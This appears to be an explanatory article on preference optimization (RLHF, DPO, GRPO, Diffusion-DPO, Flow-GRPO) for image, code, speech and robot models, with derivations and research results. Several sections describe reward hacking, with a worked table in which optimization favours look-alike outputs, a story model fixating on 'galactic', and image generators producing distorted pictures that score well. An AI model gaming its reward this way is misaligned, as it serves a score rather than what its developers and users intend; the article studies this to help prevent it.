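# Preference optimization for image, code, speech and robot models, and what alignment means there

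## What is preference optimization, and what can it optimize besides conversation?

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training AI models to produce outputs that people, or some stand-in for people, rate higher. It became widely known through chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with one version of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now use the same methods on models that generate images, write code, produce speech and control robots.

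Conversation was a fairly late application of preference optimization. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea back to experiments in which people scored a software agent's actions while it learned. In the best-known early version, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games. People picked the better of two short stretches of play, and the agents learned from those choices. Language models followed in 2019 and ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In all these cases, people can recognize the goal but can't easily write it down as a formula.

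An image generator outputs a grid of pixels. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. A code generator outputs the text of a program, which a computer can run. A speech generator outputs a sound recording, usually of a given text in a given voice. A robot policy outputs movements. Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and send commands to the motors.

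### From comparisons to a score

The standard pipeline has three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of good outputs so that it can do the task. Then people compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any output a score meant to predict human judgment. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its outputs get higher scores.

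Preference optimization uses comparisons mostly because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Someone who can't draw can still say which of two drawings looks more like a horse. But the choice is only relative, so the preferred drawing can still be wrong, for example if both horses have five legs.

To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every output y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

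P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset.

The formula depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. It also uses a single number for each output, so if half the raters love a picture and half hate it, the reward model gives it a score in the middle.

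### Raising the score without wandering off

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives output y for some fixed prompt, and π₀(y) for the probability under the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The standard objective is to maximize

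average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the policy itself supplies the outputs in the average. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours outputs that the reference policy almost never made. The number β sets how much each unit of drift costs.

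*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it learned from, so its scores become unreliable when the policy drifts far from them. The penalty also helps prevent mode collapse, where a model produces only a narrow range of high-scoring outputs. Researchers have tried and dropped many other restraints, but according to Lambert, most RLHF systems still used this one in 2026.

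The objective has an exact solution, and a short derivation gives it. Define a new policy by

π̂(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible outputs, there to make the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π̂)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π̂. So π̂ is the best possible policy. Its probability for each output is the reference probability times the exponential of the output's reward divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

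An example with three kinds of output makes this concrete. Suppose the reference policy makes good outputs 20% of the time. Another 10% are look-alikes, which are bad but which raters can't distinguish from good ones, and the remaining 70% are plain failures. Good outputs and look-alikes both score 1, failures score 0, and β is 0.5. The exponential of 1/0.5 is about 7.39, so:

| Output | Before | Score | Before × exp(score/β) | After |
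| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 20% | 1 | 1.48 | 51% |
| Look-alike | 10% | 1 | 0.74 | 25% |
| Plain failure | 70% | 0 | 0.70 | 24% |

Training cuts failures from 70% to 24% and makes a good output two and a half times as likely, which is a success by most standards. But look-alikes also become two and a half times as likely, so there are still two good outputs for every look-alike. No choice of β will change that ratio, because β acts only through the score, and good outputs and look-alikes have the same score.

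(One might ask why the optimum isn't a policy that makes good outputs every time. Such a policy would average a full score of 1, but it would pay a KL penalty of about 0.80, for a total of 0.20. The mixture in the table earns an average score of 0.76 and pays about 0.22, for a total of 0.54.)

The equal scores are the problem, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that something like them is unavoidable. A score reduces many qualities to one number, so different behaviours end up with the same value. In their example, a flawed evaluator gives a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated one the same score.

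### Skipping the reward model, or skipping the critic

Developers can't compute the best policy directly from its formula because Z is a sum over every possible output, and nobody can list every possible program or picture. Instead, they train a model to approximate that policy, and two methods are now common.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

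r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

This still contains the impossible Z. But Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. Write w for the output that won the comparison and l for the one that lost. The probability of the human choice becomes

P(w beats l) = σ( β · log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

A language model can compute every probability on the right. The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of the whole expression, averaged over the dataset, and ordinary gradient descent can minimize it. Each step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the step is larger where the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. When the researchers tried a version without this weighting, the model degenerated, in one case repeating the word "when" over and over.

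In their experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than the usual reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. It needs a probability for the whole output, so image researchers had to adapt the loss to step-by-step denoising. Roboticists apply it to rollouts, which are recordings of complete attempts at a task. Dropping the reward model doesn't remove the look-alikes, because DPO aims at the same optimum and, with unlimited data, would end at the same 51%, 25% and 24%.

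The other route keeps the reinforcement learning but makes it cheaper. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect, so that the policy can learn from outputs that beat the expectation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the expectation by sampling. The policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, each output gets a score, and the group's average serves as the baseline:

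advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, with a limit on the size of each step and a KL penalty in the loss. If a group of ten outputs happens to match the example above, with two good outputs, one look-alike and seven failures, the average score is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. The two good outputs and the look-alike each get an advantage of about +1.5, and each failure gets about −0.65.

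With 64 outputs per question, GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition mathematics problems and from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school ones. A learned reward model scored the outputs in that experiment, but GRPO can instead use a verifiable reward, which a program computes, for instance by running unit tests on code or counting the objects in a picture. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), verifiable rewards are now the standard in mathematics and code, partly because training against them can go on much longer before it goes wrong.

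### Reward hacking

Training raises a score, called the proxy reward, that stands in for the intended goal. "Going wrong" here means reward hacking, which is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the goal or that damage it.

In the example so far the look-alikes only kept pace with the good outputs. Suppose instead that they please raters slightly more, and score 1.2 where good outputs score 1. Lowering β, which allows more drift from the reference policy, now gives the following:

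| | Good | Look-alike | Failure | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 34% | 21% | 0.85 |
| β = 0.3 | 48% | 46% | 6% | 1.03 |
| β = 0.1 | 21% | 79% | under 1% | 1.16 |
| β = 0.05 | 4% | 96% | under 1% | 1.19 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, while the share of good outputs rises at first and then falls well below where it started. This is different from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the policy gets better at earning the score on any prompt, but the score was slightly wrong, and strong optimization led the policy to exploit that small error in nearly all its outputs.

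Researchers disagree somewhat about where on such a table the hacking begins. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which a proxy is hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true goal rank in opposite orders. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic then scores higher than one that cleans both other rooms, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen, even though the kitchen is still missing.

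That encouraging result applies to a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. The same researchers prove that once policies can mix their actions in any proportion, no proxy is safe in this sense unless the proxy and true rewards rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy as equally good. This worst-case result shows that some change that raises the proxy score could lower the true reward, but it doesn't establish how often training will find such a change.

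*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. With the untrained model as the base, only the last row of the table qualifies, where good outputs fall from 20% to 4%. At β = 0.1, users get many look-alike outputs but are still barely better off than before. The broad definition also counts the β = 0.1 row as hacking, and it is more useful for pictures and voices, where a model can improve overall but also acquire an irritating habit.

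The pattern in the table also occurs in practice. In 2026, Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The reward model's score kept rising, but the score on an external creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end of training. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, which presumably no rater had asked for. The benchmark only estimates quality, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the stories clearly collapsed onto one theme. The researchers then had a second language model read samples during training and write penalties for such habits. With these penalties, the benchmark score ended at 60.5.

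### What a good chatbot was supposed to be

A proxy can only be wrong relative to some goal, and the field soon agreed on how to state the goal for chat assistants. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defined an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless".

A helpful assistant, on their account, clearly tries to do the task or answer the question, concisely, and asks for missing details. Ideally it also redirects people who ask for the wrong thing, such as someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and doesn't overstate its certainty. When it claims 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time. It should also be honest about its own abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offensive and discriminatory language, politely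 refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care where its advice could have serious consequences.

The researchers didn't present this as a finished theory. They chose the words partly because they are easy to remember, expected people and cultures to differ on what counts as harm, and left responsibility for the exact definition with whoever deploys the system. They also saw that the criteria conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with hurting someone else. The person who would be hurt is a third party, meaning someone who is affected by an output but neither asked for it nor rated it. Raters in a comparison study choose which of two outputs they prefer, so a third party's interests count only if the raters happen to think of them.

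In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers kept the definition and called it a pragmatic choice. They also worried that their training might align models only "on the surface".

Much of the 2021 wording assumes an exchange of text, in which the model can ask follow-up questions and state how confident it is. An image model that returns only a picture, or a robot that closes its gripper on a cup, does neither.

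### Taste, correctness and physical outcome

The biggest differences between chatbots and the other models are what the score stands for and who or what can check it.

Preference optimization sometimes targets taste, which only people can judge. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with the choice between two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish, which depends on preference. The look of a picture and the warmth of a voice are also matters of preference. Companies can collect these preferences in bulk. Midjourney, like most popular image generators, shows users several pictures per request, and such companies train on which one the user picks. Taste has no outside standard, so a learned reward model for it can be corrected only with more human judgments.

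Correctness is different because a program can partly check it. Code either passes its tests or fails them, and this affects how useful human comparisons are. Askell and colleagues compared models that learned from better and worse examples with models that only imitated good ones. Learning from comparisons did much better where outputs lie on a long scale of quality, as summaries do, but it had little or no advantage where the label was pass or fail, such as whether a Python function passes its tests. The experiment measured how well models could tell outputs apart, not whether they could produce better ones. Automatic checks also miss things. A test checks only what its writer thought to check, and Wang and colleagues point out that a reward for the right final answer doesn't measure how the model got there.

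A camera or sensor can often detect a physical outcome, such as whether a cup is on the shelf or on the floor. In that way physical outcomes resemble correctness, but training a robot is quite unlike training a chatbot. In standard RLHF the prompts come from a fixed list, and a bad answer has no effect on the next prompt. Each movement a robot makes changes the scene it has to deal with next, so one clumsy grasp in the first second can spoil the remaining thirty. Trying things out is also slow, and the effects may be irreversible. A developer can score and delete sixty-four bad pictures, but sixty-four bad attempts at pouring hot water will spill water in the kitchen and could burn a bystander.

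These targets don't correspond one-to-one with the four kinds of model. A program can count the dogs in a picture that was supposed to have three, but it can't determine whether the picture is good. Speech software can transcribe a synthetic voice to check the words, while listeners judge whether it sounds natural. Working code can be hard to read. A robot that folds towels has to handle the cloth successfully and also fold it the way its user prefers. So developers often combine several scores, each of which can be high for outputs that lack the quality it is meant to measure, and they have to decide how much weight to give each one. That decision is a judgment about what the model is for, and philosophers dispute whether satisfying preferences is the right aim.

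## How is an image generator trained on human preferences?

The first step is almost the same as for chatbots. People compare images, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Training the generator on those preferences is harder, because reinforcement learning and DPO, in their usual forms, both need the probability that the model gives to a finished output, and nobody can compute this exactly for a diffusion model. Between 2023 and 2025 researchers found several ways around this problem, and current training methods still build on them.

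### Scoring a picture

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the first general-purpose reward model for generated images. They took real users' prompts from a public collection, with four to nine generated images for each. Annotators from a data-labelling company rated every image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity (extra limbs lowered the rating) and its harmlessness, then ranked the images from best to worst. Ranking is efficient because ordering nine images gives up to 36 pairwise comparisons. In two months, this work produced 136,892 pairs for 8,878 prompts, and the team fitted the reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry loss.

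On 466 prompts kept aside for testing, ImageReward scored the human annotator's preferred image higher in 65.1% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. CLIP, a widely used network that measures how well an image matches a text, got 54.8%, and a popular predictor of aesthetic ratings got 57.4%. People often disagree about these choices too. In a separate check, two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time. ImageReward's scores are more dependable when averaged. Ranking six image generators by average score gave the same order as the researchers' ranking by hand.

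Another well-known scorer, the reward model PickScore, was trained on *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), a dataset of choices made by people using a web app to create pictures for themselves. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images and picked the better one, and the app then replaced the loser with a new image. The dataset soon grew to more than a million examples. It allows ties and records which user made each choice, which lets researchers study individual tastes, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) notes. PickScore predicted people's choices better than any other public scorer of the time. The ImageReward team criticised such data as noisy clicking without consistent standards. But trained annotators following a manual may want different things from a picture than the people who asked for it.

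The Human Preference Score (HPS) series prioritized large datasets. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) used 798,000 choices over 434,000 images. Each pair of images came from two different generators given the same prompt, and one annotator chose between them. The researchers also used ChatGPT to clean up the prompts. For example, it rewrote "queen goddess isis" and the string of style tags and artists' names that followed as a plain sentence about a regal picture of the goddess.

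Image generators improve quickly, so a reward model trained only on images from older ones soon has to score images unlike those it has seen. *HPSv3* (2025) therefore added real photographs, images from newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, and choices that Midjourney users had made on Discord. Its dataset has about 1.17 million pairs of images, each judged by 9 to 19 annotators.

### From noise to a finished image

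To train a diffusion model, developers take a real image, mix in random noise, and have a neural network predict the noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise they added. They repeat this at every noise level, from faint grain to pure noise.

Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws an image of pure noise, x_T. The network estimates the noise in it, and the sampler removes some of that noise, usually adds a little fresh noise, and arrives at a slightly cleaner image, x_(T−1). After perhaps 50 such steps it reaches the finished image, x_0. (Most generators do all this on a compressed version of the image and decode it into pixels at the end.) One step looks like this:

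x_(t−1) = μ(x_t, prompt) + σ_t · fresh noise

Here μ is the network's prediction of the next image, and σ_t is a fixed number that sets how much randomness the step adds. The next image therefore follows a bell curve centered on μ, so we can compute the probability of a single step.

The trouble comes with the whole picture. Many different sequences of noisy images can end in the same x_0, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

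p(x_0) = ∫ p(x_T) · p(x_(T−1) | x_T) · … · p(x_0 | x_1) dx_1 … dx_T

That is an integral over every possible intermediate image at every step. A language model has no such problem, because a given sequence of tokens can arise in only one way, and its probability is a product of known numbers. (Some image generators also produce pictures token by token, and *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes several that developers train with GRPO. The workarounds below are for the rest.)

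### Treating each step as an action

In 2023 two groups independently stopped looking at the finished picture and looked at the steps instead. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, called their version denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). The model's situation at each moment is the prompt and the current noisy image, its action is the next image, and the reward arrives only after the last step. The policy is now the bell curve for one step, which has a known probability. The gradient of the average reward is

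average of r(x_0) · Σ_t ∇ log p(x_(t−1) | x_t, prompt)

Suppose the network's best guess for some pixel at some step is 0.50, and random noise makes it 0.53. If the finished image earns a high reward, the update moves the guess for that situation towards 0.53. Most of these random changes had nothing to do with the reward, but the updates they cause tend to cancel over thousands of images.

Black and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator. One reward was the size of the compressed image file, a good test because captions almost never mention file size, so prompts can't control it. Another was the similarity between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the image. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as washing dishes. The original model never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so it would have had nothing to learn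 from if trained on that prompt alone, but training on easier prompts improved its results on this one. The training also helped with new prompts, such as a duck taking an exam. On file size and aesthetic scores, DDPO clearly beat the simpler approach of retraining the model on its own images with extra weight on the high-scoring ones.

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) added a KL penalty. The exact penalty would compare the probabilities of finished images, which are unknown. The paper proved that this penalty is never larger than the sum of the penalties for the separate steps, which are easy to compute. When the trained and original models add the same amount of noise, the penalty for one step is the squared distance between their predictions, divided by 2σ_t². Keeping the sum small guarantees that the distribution of finished images stays close to the original model's.

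Stable Diffusion tended to respond to the prompt "Four roses" with pictures related to whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After training against ImageReward, it drew flowers. In a more systematic test, which used four prompts and a separate model trained for each, eight raters preferred these models' images to those of a model trained by reward-weighted imitation, both for quality and for match to the prompt. Training on 104 prompts at once raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55. Training maximized that same score, so it is more reassuring that a separate aesthetic score stayed about the same (5.39 before, 5.43 after).

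### Following the reward's gradient

DDPO and DPOK use a single score per picture. But a reward model is itself a neural network, so developers can also compute the gradient of the score, which shows how each pixel would have to change to raise it, and pass that gradient back through the sampler to the generator's weights. This uses far more information per image, but the reward must be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in the picture gives a proportionate change in the score. A count of objects would need some smooth approximation.

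The ImageReward paper also introduced the first method of this kind, reward feedback learning (ReFL). After about 30 of 40 denoising steps, the reward model's scores already separated good pictures from bad ones. So ReFL denoises up to a random point in the last ten steps, jumps straight to an estimate of the finished image, scores it, and sends the gradient back through that one jump. It mixes in ordinary training on real images to keep the model stable. On 466 real users' prompts, people preferred the result to the original Stable Diffusion 58.8% of the time. The best rival method, which retrained the model on data filtered by the reward, reached 55.2%.

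Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, sent the gradient further back, through all 50 steps. Their method, DRaFT, scores the finished image rather than an estimate of it. They report that it maximized an aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. But gradients could grow out of control over the full chain, and the researchers got better results by sending the gradient through only the last few steps. Using only the final step gave the best trade-off between reward and computing time.

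In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) instead sent the gradient back through a random number of steps, from none to all 50, a method they called AlignProp. They switched off the trained changes for different parts of the process and found that the early steps mostly affect what is in the picture, while the late ones affect fine detail. Training only the last step might therefore improve the look of an image without fixing its content. The full calculation would have needed about a terabyte of graphics memory, which they reduced to 15 gigabytes by training small add-on matrices and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them.

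In the ReFL experiments, training through only the last step was very unstable and gave bad results, but Clark and colleagues found it the most efficient choice. The setups differ in several ways, such as DRaFT training only add-on matrices, so it's hard to say which one explains the conflict. The groups agree more on the danger of efficient optimization. DRaFT eventually produced nearly identical high-scoring images, and AlignProp without the random cut-off did so within two passes through the training prompts.

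*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, concludes that gradient methods are clearly faster and often achieve better final performance.

### Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, applies DPO to pairs of existing images and replaces the missing probabilities in the loss with denoising errors.

The replacement works because of an inequality that already underlies diffusion training:

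−log p(x_0) ≤ weighted sum of squared denoising errors + constant

If a model can accurately restore a picture from every level of noise, the picture must have a fairly high probability under that model. The constant is the same for the policy and the reference policy, so subtracting one bound from the other cancels it. The remaining quantity, the reference policy's error minus the policy's error, is only a stand-in for log(π(x)/π₀(x)), because the difference between two bounds isn't itself a bound. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call it a "tractable surrogate" in *ToPO*.

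Write e(x) for the policy's squared error when it predicts the noise in a noised copy of image x, and e₀(x) for the reference policy's error on the same copy. As before, w is the winner and l is the loser. With all the step weights set to 1, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · [ (e₀(w) − e(w)) − (e₀(l) − e(l)) ] )

Each update picks a noise level at random, adds noise to both images and computes the four errors. Here is a pair with invented values, where the reference policy's errors are 0.30 on the winner and 0.25 on the loser, and β is 50:

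| | Policy's error on winner | Policy's error on loser | Value in square brackets | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of training | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Later, version A | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Later, version B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference policy, so the expression in brackets is zero. The gradient then pushes the error on the winner down and the error on the loser up with equal force (25 units of loss per unit of error), so the model learns to restore the picture people liked and unlearns how to restore the one they rejected. In version A, this has worked as intended, and the force has dropped to about 9 because the pair is now mostly in the right order.

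Version B has the same loss, but the policy has become worse at restoring both pictures, and more so for the loser. A falling loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become more likely to make pictures like the winners.

### Adding randomness to a deterministic sampler

By 2025 the leading open image generators had moved from classic diffusion to flow matching, which created a new problem for reinforcement learning. In flow matching, a partly noised image is a blend, (1 − t) · image + t · noise, and the network predicts the direction from one to the other. The sampler follows this direction in small steps without adding fresh noise, so the starting noise fully determines the picture. Each step then has a single outcome instead of a bell curve of possible ones, so reinforcement learning can't find improvements by trying slightly different steps.

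Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, put the randomness back. In the notation of *Neighbor GRPO* (2025), a later paper, the new step is

next image = deterministic next image − (σ_t²/2t) · estimated noise + σ_t · fresh noise

The sampler removes slightly more of the old noise than it otherwise would and replaces it with fresh noise. With the right amounts and small enough steps, the images at every noise level have the same overall distribution as before. Each step is now a random draw from a bell curve, so GRPO can calculate the step's probability and make the steps that led to a group's above-average images more likely.

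Generating all those images is slow, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training and the usual 40 afterwards. The training images looked worse but were good enough to rank, and training ran more than four times as fast. The amount of noise also mattered, since too little slowed learning and too much degraded the images so badly that they all scored zero.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with both verifiable rewards and PickScore. For counting prompts, the reward was 1 − |objects made − objects requested| / objects requested, based on an object detector's count, so an image with three giraffes instead of four would get a reward of 0.75. Accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about counts, colours and positions, rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On prompts asking for signs with specific text, accuracy rose from 59% to 92%.

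The GenEval result calls for caution because the training prompts came from the benchmark's own templates and the reward was the benchmark's own test. The gains shrank as the researchers moved further from that setting, but they didn't disappear. After training on pictures of two to four objects, the model's accuracy on requests for five or six rose from 13% to 48%. On a different benchmark with other objects and relations, the score for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.29 to 0.54 and the counting score from 0.59 to 0.68, while the texture score fell very slightly.

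Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, had the same idea at about the same time and extended it to video, with several different practical choices. They started all the images in a group from the same noise, because separate starting points made video training unstable. To save time, they used a random 60% of the denoising steps in each update. When they used several reward models, they computed a separate advantage for each and added the advantages together, because the raw scores have different scales. They also dropped the KL penalty after finding that it made little difference, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, training without it reached the same GenEval accuracy and damaged image quality.

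Xue and colleagues also compared the main families of methods on an older version of Stable Diffusion. They trained it separately on an HPS reward and on CLIP's text-match score:

| Method | HPS | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 0.239 | 0.363 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced DanceGRPO, the winning method, and it measures only how far each method raises the score it trained on. ReFL comes so close that DanceGRPO's flexibility is a stronger argument for it than these numbers. DanceGRPO works with rewards that have no gradient, and it avoids the extra memory needed to pass gradients through a video model. On HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, it raised a learned score for motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85. That score was again the training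 reward, but human artists also preferred the trained models' outputs in tests of image, text-to-video and image-to-video generation, each with 200 to 240 prompts.

### What developers use now

In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that production models relied mainly on DPO and ReFL because older reinforcement learning methods had been unstable at large scale. Research has since moved towards GRPO. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes rapid growth since mid-2025 in work around Flow-GRPO, covering images, video, 3D objects, speech enhancement and robot policies. *AdaGRPO* (2026) still adds randomness to the sampler, while *Neighbor GRPO* keeps the sampler deterministic and gets its comparisons another way.

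The companies that make commercial generators are closely involved in this research, though a method's popularity among researchers doesn't establish that commercial generators use it. ByteDance's research group led DanceGRPO, and several of the people behind Flow-GRPO work at Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video generator. Diffusion-DPO also remains in wide use. The *ToPO* paper, from September 2026, calls it a standard basis for training on a fixed set of comparisons, where a major attraction is that it needs little compute.

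Much of the newest work is about how to divide credit among the denoising steps. A single score or choice applies to a whole picture, and most methods spread it evenly over every step. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore or Converge?* that this is a mistake, because the early steps are mostly noise and have little to do with the final score, while the last ones can only exaggerate details. Their method applies the preference reward only in the middle steps. It rewards moving away from the starting noise in the early steps and encourages the image to settle in the last ones. They report reward scores about 27% higher and more variety.

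*ToPO* deals with the same problem for Diffusion-DPO, in space as well as time. Suppose the prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, and one picture wins because the number is legible. The two pictures will also differ in background, pose and lighting, and ordinary Diffusion-DPO trains on all these differences equally. ToPO adds the same noise to both pictures and checks where the reference policy's errors differ most. It then gives those places more weight, especially if the model's attention maps connect them to words in the prompt. In a blind test with equal training budgets, raters preferred ToPO's images to those of ordinary Diffusion-DPO in 63% to 71% of comparisons.

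## What goes wrong when an image generator pursues a preference score?

Preference training usually improves an image generator at first. If it goes on for long enough, the score keeps rising while the pictures get worse in ways the score doesn't measure. The faults depend on the score. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) separated the faults of each score by training the same model on one score at a time.

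### One model, three scores

The experiment used copies of Janus-Pro, an open DeepSeek model that generates pictures token by token, and planned about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning for each. One copy's reward was the Human Preference Score (HPS), a proxy for taste. Another's came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture. A third's came from ORM, a multimodal language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt.

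Each copy improved on its own score and got worse on others. Training on HPS also raised a separate aesthetic score, but the pictures less often contained the right objects in the right arrangement. Training on the detector or the text-match judge lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and a measure of image quality. Three broader scores not used in training, including PickScore, did not rise consistently in any run. If the pictures had been improving overall, at least some of those scores should have gone up.

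HPS training produced images with vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, over-saturated colours. Training on the detector or the judge produced simple scenes with little besides a central object. Every version produced distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body that merged into a bear's head.

It's less clear that the models got worse overall. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. They trained a small and a larger Janus-Pro with each of the three rewards and with a combination of HPS and the detector. Of these eight runs, only training the larger model on HPS alone lowered the overall rating. That model's aesthetic rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Judged by GPT-4o's rating, which is itself a proxy, only one run meets the strict definition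 of reward hacking, in which the model ends up worse than it started.

### Distorted objects

To find out why the distortions persisted with every reward, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair shared a prompt, but only one was visibly damaged. A good scorer should prefer the undamaged one. The table counts a tie as half a correct answer, so guessing would score about 0.50.

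| Scorer | Accuracy | Prefers undamaged | Prefers damaged | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

HPS is barely better than chance, and the Aesthetic Score is higher for the damaged picture more often than not. When the detector gives the two pictures different scores, it is right 46 times out of 59, but it usually gives them the same score. In those ties, the damaged pictures are look-alikes in the sense of the earlier worked example, and training on the detector does not steer the model away from them.

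Hong and colleagues describe the distortions as exploitation of a loophole. But their measurements mainly show that none of these rewards reduced the distortions, which is at least as consistent with training failing to remove them. Some were probably there before training.

ArtifactReward, in the top row, is their remedy. It uses Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and leaves its weights alone. Only the question changes. The process starts with a plain question about whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. A program puts this question to the model for about 200 labelled pictures and collects the mistakes. A language model then reflects on the mistakes and rewrites the question, the program keeps the versions that best predict the labels, and the cycle repeats. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending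 errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate surrealism. The reward comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

score = p(no) / (p(no) + p(yes))

For a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave the undamaged picture 0.329 and the damaged one 0.336. The detector gave both pictures 0.4 and ORM gave both a perfect 1.0. ArtifactReward gave the undamaged picture 0.75 and the damaged one 0.27.

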